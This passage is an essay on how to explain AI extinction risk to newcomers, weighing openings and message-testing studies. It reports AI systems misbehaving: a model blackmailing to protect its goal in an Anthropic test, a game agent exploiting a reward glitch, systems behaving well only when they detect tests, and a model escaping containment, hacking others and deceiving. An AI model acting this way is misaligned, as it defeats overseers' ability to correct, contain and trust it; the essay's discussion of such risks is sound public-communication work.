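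The next step is to explain how a system's aims could differ from ours. Newcomers often suppose that the machine would have to become conscious or start to hate people. The sentence "Training rewards whatever scores well, which may differ from what people wanted" avoids suggesting either. Mike gives the good example of an AI system that learned to play a racing game. It found a glitch that gave it extra points for crashing, so it crashed over and over and never finished the race. He also uses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, which is more famous but easier to dismiss. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined these arguments closely, thinks most of them rely on fuzzy concepts and toy thought experiments. The racing game is a real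 case rather than a thought experiment, though its stakes are far lower than the end of the world.

The next step is to explain why people might fail to correct a system with the wrong aims. The usual reply is that we could just unplug it, and many of the AI experts Field surveyed agreed. The answer has two parts: "People can switch off a system only if they notice in time that something is wrong. A capable system that is pursuing an aim has a reason to keep them from noticing." Mike cites a test in which Anthropic gave a model a goal and an opportunity to protect that goal by blackmail. The model used blackmail in 55% of cases when it took the situation to be real, and in 6% when it thought it was in a test. An explainer that uses this result should add that Anthropic contrived the situation and that no real person was in danger.

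By now the reader will want to know whether experts believe any of this. A fair summary is "In one large survey, at least half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. Others think the danger is remote." This corrects both newcomers who assume that only cranks are worried and those who, after hearing several famous scientists, assume that everyone in the field agrees. Mike quotes several people who are worried and no expert who thinks they are wrong. He could have cited the view, published by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, that AI companies are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, though the problem must eventually be faced. The claim that they are not very close has become harder to defend as AI systems have taken on longer tasks, but a newcomer should still know that informed people hold it.

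The last step is to explain what people can do about the risk. By this point, a reader may think that the situation is hopeless or that somebody must already be handling it. Mike answers the second view by pointing out that in 2023 about 300 researchers were improving AI for every one working on its safety. To a reader who feels hopeless, a writer could say, "Governments can require independent safety tests before a company releases a system, and more researchers can work on ways to check what it has learned."

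### Intelligence, alignment and existential

People often argue about the word "intelligence" in ways that have little to do with the danger. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a debate about whether AI is an existential risk, in which the two computer scientists spent much of their time on what the word means. Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. That may be true, but safety depends on what the system does, and it can understand what someone wanted and still do something else.

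In a post listed in the index *AI Safety Public Materials*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna advises people to talk about capabilities rather than intelligence. She argues that people define intelligence in different ways and that many connect it with consciousness, though a system could be dangerous without being conscious. She therefore prefers "superhuman capabilities" to "superintelligence". She doesn't want to ban the word "intelligence" altogether, because some AI researchers are trying to build machines that understand the world.

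One drawback of her advice is that capabilities can sound optional, so a reader may ask why anyone would build an AI that can deceive. One reply is that companies are trying to make systems that are good at nearly everything, and some abilities come with others. A program that gets good enough at chess may learn to set traps without anyone asking for a deceptive program.

"Alignment" is worse, because it suggests car wheels or party politics. Even some of the AI experts in Field's survey didn't know the term, so a writer can't reasonably expect Ines to know it. Specialists sometimes need finer distinctions. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) praises the researcher Andrew Critch for separating "delegation" from "alignment", and "existential safety" from safety in general. A newcomer would need a definition for each of these terms, and is better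 off with "getting an AI system to do what people intend".

"Existential" may remind people of French philosophy, or of a company about to go bankrupt. A writer who means extinction can say "could kill everyone". If the piece also covers permanent dictatorship, it should describe that, since few people would guess that "existential risk" includes a future in which most people survive.

### A draft in nine steps

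Mike posted his introduction to AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 to get feedback. He had written it for smart, sceptical people who had never thought seriously about the subject. Near the beginning, he tells a story in nine short steps, from today's AI to the end of humanity, and a newcomer has to fill a gap at each step.

| Step in Mike's draft | What a newcomer still needs to know |
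|---|---|
| 1. AI gets smart | What it means for AI to "think", and why a better chatbot would be dangerous |
| 2. Safety takes a back seat | Why no company would test its systems carefully enough |
| 3. We don't fully understand AI | Why this matters, when doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands |
| 4. AI surpasses humans | How a system that writes and codes becomes better than people at everything |
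| 5. AI improves itself | Why each round would go faster instead of running short of chips or ideas |
| 6. Misalignment goes unnoticed | What "aligned" means, where the wrong aims came from, and why the system would hide them |
| 7. We lose control | Why being cleverer than people would let a system prevent its own shutdown |
| 8. It seeks resources | Why it would want more energy and raw materials |
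| 9. Humans get in the way | Why it would remove people instead of working around them, and how it could |

The draft fills several of these gaps later, when it explains the race between companies, how training works, why shutdown might be hard, and why more resources help with almost any goal. But the story ends with "Game over" and a skull, and a sceptic may well stop reading there. Moving the explanation of training ahead of the story would help most, because the third and sixth steps both depend on it.

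The fourth step says only that AI becomes better than humans at everything, and lists a few skills. Elsewhere Mike mentions that ChatGPT went from two-second engineering tasks to two-hour ones in six years. That figure is now out of date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published newer ones in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. With those, the step could read:

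> AI systems are taking on increasingly long tasks. In March 2025 the best of them could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 they could do the same with some tasks that would take 27 hours. Most jobs include work that these tests leave out, and progress could slow down. But the leading companies are trying to build systems that can do nearly any mental work, and there is no obvious reason why progress would stop at the human level.

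The sixth step has the largest gap. In Mike's version the AI "was never fully aligned with human values" and learned to hide its reasoning, and the reader has to take both on trust. The rewrite can take its point about tests from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*:

> Companies train an AI system by rewarding answers that get high ratings. Usually the system gets a high rating by doing what people want, but sometimes it can get one by only appearing to. Because both are rewarded, it may learn to keep up appearances instead of doing what people want. Safety tests might not reveal this, because newer systems are better at recognising when they are being tested, and a system that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. The company could then release the system without knowing that anything was wrong.

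Both rewrites are much longer than the originals, so something else needs to be cut. The fifth step is a good candidate, because the story works without it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the argument as a series of premises and includes rapid self-improvement as only one of several ways AI systems could become powerful enough to take control. The last two steps could also be merged.

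### Which objections to answer

After the story, Mike answers eleven questions from an imaginary sceptic, which is a lot for a first piece. A writer could answer only the objections that would stop a reader from accepting the conclusion. One is that people can always unplug a dangerous AI, because a reader who believes this has no reason to worry about the rest. A reader who thinks human-level AI will take 30 years instead of five can still accept nearly all of the argument and disagree only about the date.

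By this test, a first piece has to explain why a machine without feelings would harm anyone, why its makers can't just order it not to, why people might not be able to switch it off, and how something inside a computer could hurt people outside it. It should also explain why companies would build such a thing, because otherwise the story seems to depend on their being stupid. It can leave out whether machines could be conscious and whether an AI would surpass us in days or in years.

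Mike's answer about the outside world is his weakest. He quotes the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who compares people facing a superintelligence to squirrels facing humans, and says that we can't know what method it would use. Nobody can predict the details, but a sceptic will hear this as an excuse for not having any. Mike then suggests drones, manufactured viruses, human helpers, or waste heat from the AI's power supply overheating the planet. Human helpers are the easiest to believe, because people already take instructions from strangers online. The waste heat will remind many readers of science fiction, despite the promise in the title to leave that behind.

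A writer's choice of scenario also creates some of the objections they have to answer. Garfinkel is concerned that the classic scenarios often involve a massive jump in the abilities of a single system. Mike's story includes such a jump, so he needs to defend it. He would not need to if the story had many systems improving gradually and people handing them more and more work.

### When a text is too easy

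Plain writing helps newcomers. In a study by August, Smith and colleagues (2024), readers with little or no background in a scientific topic often had the best experience with the simplest summaries. In *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, an experiment with 166 people, participants understood psychology research more accurately from plain-language summaries than from scientific abstracts. But text that is easy to follow can also make readers overconfident.

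The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have spent more than a decade studying how accessible science writing affects readers. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes one of their experiments, in which 73 German adults imagined that a friend had asked them about a medical claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read four real articles, two from publications for experts and two from the popular press. After the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims, felt more confident that they understood the issue and were less likely to say that they needed to consult an expert. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objects that 73 people is a small sample. That is fair, but every participant read both kinds of article, which makes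 the comparison more sensitive than if different people had read each kind.

A later experiment from the same group, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), tested readers who already had an opinion. All 43 were students who strongly believed that humans are causing climate change. Each read four texts of about 240 words, two attributing climate change to human activity and two to natural causes such as changes in the sun. Within each pair, one text was full of technical terms and the other used everyday words.

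When the claim fitted what the students believed, the easy text made them agree more, find the author more credible, trust their own judgement more and feel less need for an expert. It made no detectable difference when the claim contradicted their beliefs.

If the same is true of AI, an easy explainer may make people who already fear AI overconfident, but it won't do this to sceptics. Those who are already afraid may finish a ten-minute video sure that they understand the danger and see no need to check it. They could be a large part of the audience, since most American adults already worry about AI. Nobody seems to have tested this with explainers on existential risk, and results from 43 students reading about the climate are weak evidence for it.

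The effect does occur with video. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), psychologists in Cologne showed 179 students four animated summaries of psychology research, each about two minutes long, in either plain or scientific language. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the plain versions 5.16 for trustworthiness and the scientific ones 4.56. Students who saw the plain versions were also more confident that they could judge whether the research was right (3.52 against 3.11), but they were not significantly more willing to decide without further information.

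Before the summaries, some of the students had watched a four-and-a-half-minute video about this bias, but it made no difference. A general warning at the start of an AI explainer probably won't do much either. Scharrer's group found that more specific warnings, which told readers that a claim was controversial or that its subject was complex, reduced parts of the effect.

Other results are less worrying. *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) found that easy wording had no effect on how much people trusted a text, but features that made it look scientific did. In *Gaining insight through explaining?* (2021), 155 adults read a news article about using AI to forecast severe weather, and some were asked to explain it in writing to an acquaintance. The researchers had hoped that writing an explanation would lower people's opinion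 of their own knowledge, but it did not. Participants still rated their knowledge well below that of experts, whether or not they had written an explanation.

A writer can fix this by keeping the easy words and saying exactly where the argument is uncertain. Putting the jargon back would make the argument harder for newcomers to understand. After the rewritten sixth step, for example, Mike could add, "Some researchers expect companies to catch these faults before release. Others doubt it, and nobody has settled the question."

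## Opening with extinction or with familiar harms

Besides ordering the argument, the writer has to decide what to open with, because a newcomer who gives up after two lines never reaches the argument. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether to open with extinction.

An introduction can open in three main ways. A direct opening starts with the worst outcome: "Some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone." A familiar opening starts with a harm people already recognise, such as lost jobs or a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself, and may never get to extinction. A combined opening starts with the teenager and builds towards extinction: "Nobody at the company wanted its chatbot to do this, and its safety tests didn't catch it. The same company is now trying to build a system that can do nearly any mental work."

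### Which messages would make people act

The best-known evidence for opening with familiar harms comes from a message test, which compares reactions to different wordings. The Seismic Foundation and its partners ran it in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

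Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Every question showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This method, known as maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, makes people choose, whereas many would give nearly everything a high mark on an ordinary rating scale. Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times. A message scores zero if people pick it as the best and the worst equally often.

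Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst more often than as the best, and existential risk came last. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average a lot. Mental health would have averaged zero without a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

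These scores measure what people think would move them to act, rather than what they understood. Respondents didn't have to explain anything, and a single sentence wouldn't have taught them much. The scores are also relative, because some theme has to come last in a MaxDiff test even if every message works. The lowest-ranked theme may still persuade more people than no message would.

People can also be wrong about what will motivate them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion, whose Facebook advertisements reached more than 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. People were motivated by the opposite of what they said would motivate them. Seismic's own focus groups give a reason to doubt the result for jobs in particular. Participants cared a great deal about losing work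 to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial from March 2026 was better designed for this question. Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, gives some of the results. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to be scaled to the highest-scoring harm, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a prediction of what they would do. But that figure combines the results for all the arguments, so it can't show whether people who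 read about extinction signed less often.

The trial compared 11 arguments. *The data center fight is going global*, a Social Change Lab piece published by ZNetwork, adds that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. Social Change Lab may have an interest in this result. Its *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's donors, and that fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. However, the researchers randomised the trial and registered it in advance, which makes the results harder to bias.

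Extinction came last in both tests, but a different topic came first in each. Jobs came first in the United States but far behind the environment in Britain. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest when Clearer Thinking compared 16 concerns about AI. The ranking can also change with the news. Social Change Lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in people's written answers during the week when a scandal over AI-made nude images got the most attention. A writer who wants to open with a familiar harm therefore has to find out which harms are familiar to the intended readers at the time.

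The forum post also compares a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, while the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest, and people who oppose a data centre may be thinking only of their water and electricity bills.

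### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak, all drawn from research on other subjects. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations hold for AI.

One possible explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, someone who has just thought about dying defends their existing view of the world and dismisses whatever prompted the thought. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then get attention and be forgotten. The message test counts against this explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, even though such weapons could also kill the respondent. Focus groups discussing children also kept returning to two teenagers who had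 died by suicide after using chatbots, but this may not count against the theory, which is mainly about one's own death.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists have known about this bias since the 1970s, and it affects even highly educated people who have heard of it. It may well explain why a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, feels unrealistic to many readers. It explains much less about the message test, because people hardly need to extrapolate a curve to follow a short message.

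The remaining explanation is that people engage more easily with things that relate to themselves. This fits the results best, since most people have a job or know a child. But the underlying finding, the self-reference effect, is that people remember information better when they connect it to themselves. It doesn't follow that they will write to a politician about it. Respondents without children ranked the messages about children second, so they weren't thinking only of their own households.

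Making a risk personal can also hide the larger issue. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people imagine how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. The tool made the consequences concrete but sometimes left the policy abstract. In one experiment, 13% of participants' responses about what had gone wrong described focusing on a personal predicament instead of science funding, the policy in question. An explainer that opens with a lost job could similarly leave readers worrying about their own jobs instead of the larger risk.

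Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak in 2023 when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the danger. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of a teenager's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting support. Their view that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk is now out of date. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

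### An hour of the direct argument

People who stay to hear the whole case seem to tolerate a direct opening well. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The title is itself a very direct opening. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

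*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

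| What people had heard of the argument | Number of people | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

The remaining respondent had heard nothing before that day, so the study is good evidence about people who have heard a little, but not about complete newcomers.

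The changes also look more precise than they are. The middle ranges were 20 points wide. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little raised their estimates, and if each moved up one such range, the average would rise by exactly 12 points. The fall among experts came from two people, which is too few to support any explanation, including Kestin and Soares's suggestion that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments.

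Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so he had a stake in the result. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and half started with an estimate of about 50% or more, far above the median among AI researchers. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted a week.

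People also became more confident in their estimates. Confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally be the overconfidence that Lisa Scharrer's group found in readers of easy science articles.

Even so, none of the 15 people who had heard a little lowered their estimates. If mentioning extinction made most people defensive, at least a few of them should have done so. The direct case can work with politicians too. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used it to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, even according to the forum post that argues against opening with extinction.

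Members of the public who reject the direct case may simply think other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined opposition to the 2023 statement, which calls for making AI extinction risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of opponents, was that other priorities were more important, and many named climate change. That is a natural reply to a statement that compares AI with other dangers. A writer can open with extinction without making the comparison.

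### What a few minutes can do

Ines has ten minutes on a train, so an hour's discussion at Harvard may be a poor guide to what would work for her. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reported a seemingly encouraging result from a much shorter test, in which 79% of 100 participants became more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with a short text on the subject.

The pilot had no control group of people who read nothing or read about something else. Everyone read one of four texts about the danger of AI and then rated its effect on them as "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned". Someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. The result shows that people who read a worrying text will usually say it made them more concerned.

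The differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. On a scale from −1 to 3, a story about gradually losing control of AI averaged 1.88, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals averaged 1.24. The story begins with real chatbot failures and moves in stages to a world that AI systems run, so it is close to an opening that combines familiar harms with extinction. It also took people the longest to read.

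AI Impacts, a research group, found a much smaller effect by asking a better question. In the polls described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one short argument, and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

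One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but the pollsters introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It did poorly at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. This suggests that ratings of how compelling an argument is don't mean much, which is also a problem for message tests that rely on them.

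In the first round of polling, 40 people saw counterarguments listed under each argument, and 21 lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. The pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, and estimates went up overall. This is only weak evidence, because so few people took part and the polls date from 2024, before AI risk became so familiar. But it matters to anyone who wants to be fair to the other side, because a bare list of objections can leave readers with the impression that the argument has failed. One commenter suggested following each objection with a response, so that readers would weigh the arguments and not just react to the existence of objections.

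An appeal to expert opinion did worst. The text said experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but a commenter pointed out that many readers had started with a higher estimate. The median starting estimate was 11% and the average was 24%. Reporting the experts' figures may therefore calm some readers.

Short texts work better when they include particular people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable individual victims raised it more than those about statistics, and participants also found them more vivid. Extinction has no particular victim, so a piece that opens with it is at a disadvantage unless the writer puts a person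 in the scene.

### Moving from current harms to catastrophe

An opening that combines the two tries to gain readers' trust with familiar harms they already believe in before raising extinction, which they doubt. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites the climate movement as a precedent, since it has tied immediate harms to long-term risks.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a combined script on American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four parts. It begins with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then covers early signs of something worse, future catastrophes, and the laws that could help prevent them.

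In the July round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The full details of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, emerged before the August round. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the quotes with an account of the incident, and the part of the script about catastrophe became much more persuasive. Most participants hadn't already heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

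The summary gives no sample size or scores, so "much more persuasive" is the firm's own description. Engagious also changed other things between the rounds. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, and added a claim that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

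These tests are often more useful for writing the middle of a piece than its opening. Engagious decided in advance to start with current harms and did so in both rounds. It never tested a script that began with extinction, so it couldn't show whether the order mattered. The improvement came after the firm replaced famous people's opinions with a real incident. A piece that opens with extinction could use the same incident in its second sentence.

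### Why the results seem to conflict

Results for extinction in these tests range from the worst of any theme to a 12-point shift in people's views in an evening. Differences in what the researchers gave people and what they asked explain much of this variation.

| Test | What people received | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages | Which would most make them act |
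| Social Change Lab | Reading about harms from AI | Willingness to act |
| Kestin and Soares | About an hour of talk and questions | Probability of catastrophe, before and after |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Probability of catastrophe, before and after |
| Wilson | A text of about three minutes | Whether people thought it had changed their concern |
| Engagious | A script running from current to future harms | Reactions while listening |

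People can come to think a danger is more likely without becoming more willing to act on it. Voters in Jain's poll, for example, thought extinction likely but had other priorities. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, likewise describes people in the United States, Europe and Australia who are concerned about the risk but don't make it a priority.

Climate studies that measured several outcomes found that the most effective message depends on the outcome. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) reports a trial of 17 ways of presenting the subject to 7,624 people. Showing its relevance to other people increased sharing the most, while having people imagine the future increased action the most. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a study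 of 59,000 people in which dire messages were best at getting people to share information. A frightening opening may therefore be shared widely even if it leads few people to campaign.

Soares also spoke to people who had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and he had time to explain how it would happen. Seismic's respondents were ordinary survey panelists. A one-line message about extinction leaves out that explanation, so it's not surprising that they preferred a line about jobs, which doesn't need one.

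Nobody seems to have tested the same explainer with three different openings on comparable groups of readers. Until someone does, a writer has to choose an opening based on the purpose of the piece and what its readers know.

An introduction meant to help get a law passed may not need to open with extinction, or mention it at all. Engagious found that people supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, about the same majority preferred binding oversight however the institute framed the question. Marta could probably win support for her bill on independent tests by opening with children and chatbots.

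An introduction to existential risk has a different job, because its readers are supposed to come away knowing why anyone fears extinction. Ruth, the retired judge with a free afternoon, can start with the worst outcome and follow the argument from there. Ines has heard none of it and has little time, so she needs something concrete at the start and the larger claim soon after. Tomas already knows that people fear extinction. If a video begins with job losses, he may conclude that it isn't going to tell him why, and switch it off. Something like this could work for both of them:

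> In 2026 an AI system escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked other systems. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system could permanently escape human control and that everyone could die as a result. Others think this is very unlikely. Knowing how companies make these systems helps explain why they disagree.

Some familiar harms make it easier to introduce extinction than others. A chatbot that harms a teenager is a useful start, because its makers didn't intend the harm and failed to prevent it, and the same could be true of a more dangerous system. From job losses, a writer can move to a scenario in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can't take them back. A data centre's water use has no similar connection to extinction. Environmental harm came first in the British trial, but a writer who opens with it will have to change the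 subject before explaining existential risk.

### Whether a familiar opening is honest

Someone who fears extinction but writes about jobs can be accused of hiding their real concern. Readers who came for help with a local data centre may later discover that the writer cares mainly about superintelligence, and wonder what else they weren't told. The writer's efforts may also lead only to age limits for chatbots, which would do almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

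The founder who wrote *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* replies that the familiar harms are real and that people deserve a say in how a technology affects them, whatever they fear most about it. A parent who starts by worrying about AI companions may later learn why companies can't make any such system reliably safe. Trippenbach and colleagues add that the same laws can address both kinds of harm. Safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers would help with chatbots that endanger teenagers, and could later help with more capable systems.

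This is a good answer for a writer who cares about both and admits it, but a poor one for somebody who would stop mentioning the teenagers as soon as a better hook came along. A commenter on the forum post thinks fears of extinction are massively overblown and wouldn't join a movement devoted solely to them, but would join one about the harms that are plainly visible now. The commenter and organisers who fear extinction could campaign together for the same law without misleading each other. But if the organisers kept quiet about extinction to get this person's support, they would be relying on someone who might have refused had they been open about it.

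Readers may also doubt the sincerity of a writer who opens with extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Readers who agree will see an opening about extinction as advertising.

Some critics worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. This suggests that a writer can mention both dangers to the same reader without weakening concern about either, though it doesn't settle whether governments and funders get distracted.

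A writer who starts with a familiar harm can admit the larger fear early, in a sentence or two: "I care about what chatbots do to teenagers. I'm even more worried about what the same companies may build next, and most of this article is about that."

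## Writing for people who will not read a long essay

Tomas, the baker who has heard that AI might threaten humanity, looks at an article's title and length and decides whether to open it. If he does, he skims for something he doesn't already know, then reads on or leaves, perhaps meaning to come back later. A writer has to give him a reason to continue at each of these points.

### Shorter messages get more replies

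*When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More*, published in Behavioral Scientist, is an extract from a book by Jessica Lasky-Fink and Todd Rogers, a behavioural scientist at Harvard, called *Writing for Busy Readers*. It describes how they emailed 7,002 American school board members to ask them to complete a short online survey. Half received a 127-word message, and the other half received the same message with five sentences cut from the middle, leaving 49 words. The response rate was 2.7% for the long email and 4.8% for the short one. When the researchers asked 148 people to predict which email would get more responses, 67% chose the longer one, according to the Harvard Kennedy School.

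Both emails linked to the same survey, which took about five minutes. In a separate study, 29% of people who saw the short email expected the survey to take less than five minutes, compared with 15% for the long one. People seem to use the length of a message to judge how much work will follow. Others start reading but stop partway, which Rogers and Lasky-Fink call early quitting. The long email had its request at the end, so early quitters never saw it.

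Even careless cutting may do little harm. In The Campaign Workshop's *7 Questions with Todd Rogers about Voter Communication*, Rogers describes deleting every other paragraph of a Democratic fundraising email. Hired readers found the full version more coherent, but he says longer messages have never done better in these tests.

The checklist in *Writing for Busy Families + Staff* (Rogers and Lasky-Fink, 2022) also recommends including fewer ideas, making fewer requests, ordering ideas by priority and making the key information visible at once. These suggestions are sensible, but the survey experiment supports only the advice about length, because the researchers varied only length.

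Writers rarely shorten a draft unless told to. In an experiment by Gabrielle Adams and colleagues, people summarised an article about the discovery of Richard III's bones. When they then edited their summaries to improve them, 83% added words.

### What emails can teach about extinction

Rogers told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that the experiments were mostly about how school districts communicate with busy families. An argument about extinction from AI is a different kind of message, because cutting a sentence may remove the reason to believe the next one. School board members already knew what a survey was, and the sentences cut from the message to them were mostly compliments and background. The researchers also counted replies, which people could send without changing their minds about anything.

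The results are still a good guide to how many people will start reading and how many will finish. The short email got about 1.8 times as many responses. If a similar cut brought an introduction 1.8 times as many readers, the short version would do more good only if it had at least 56% of the long version's effect on each reader. A version that leaves out the reason for believing the claim could easily fall below that. In AI Impacts' polls, most people did not change their estimates after reading one short argument.

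### Conclusion, reason, doubt, next step

A short piece for busy readers should begin with its conclusion, followed by the strongest reason for it, the main doubt and one next step. Someone who stops after two sentences then still knows what the writer thinks and why. Newcomers often need the opposite order, with each claim resting on an earlier one, but a busy reader who has already heard the conclusion won't find it as strange.

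People may accept the conclusion more easily from someone with authority. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advises against simply announcing that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener will ask how and has no reason to trust the speaker's answer. García Martínez, who briefs British politicians for ControlAI, starts with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and shows them who signed it. This may work less well in print, where readers can't ask who the signatories are, as a politician can in a briefing. Appeals to authority also did poorly in AI Impacts' polls and with the conservatives in Engagious's tests.

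Including the main doubt is honest, and many readers will have thought of it anyway. But it needs a reply, or readers may conclude the argument has failed.

The next step a text proposes should be something the reader can do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, García Martínez has mentioned possible actions earlier in conversations. In a text of several pages, the writer can likewise put the next step near the top and repeat it at the end.

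### From 300 words to 30

Here is an argument for AI risk in 300 words:

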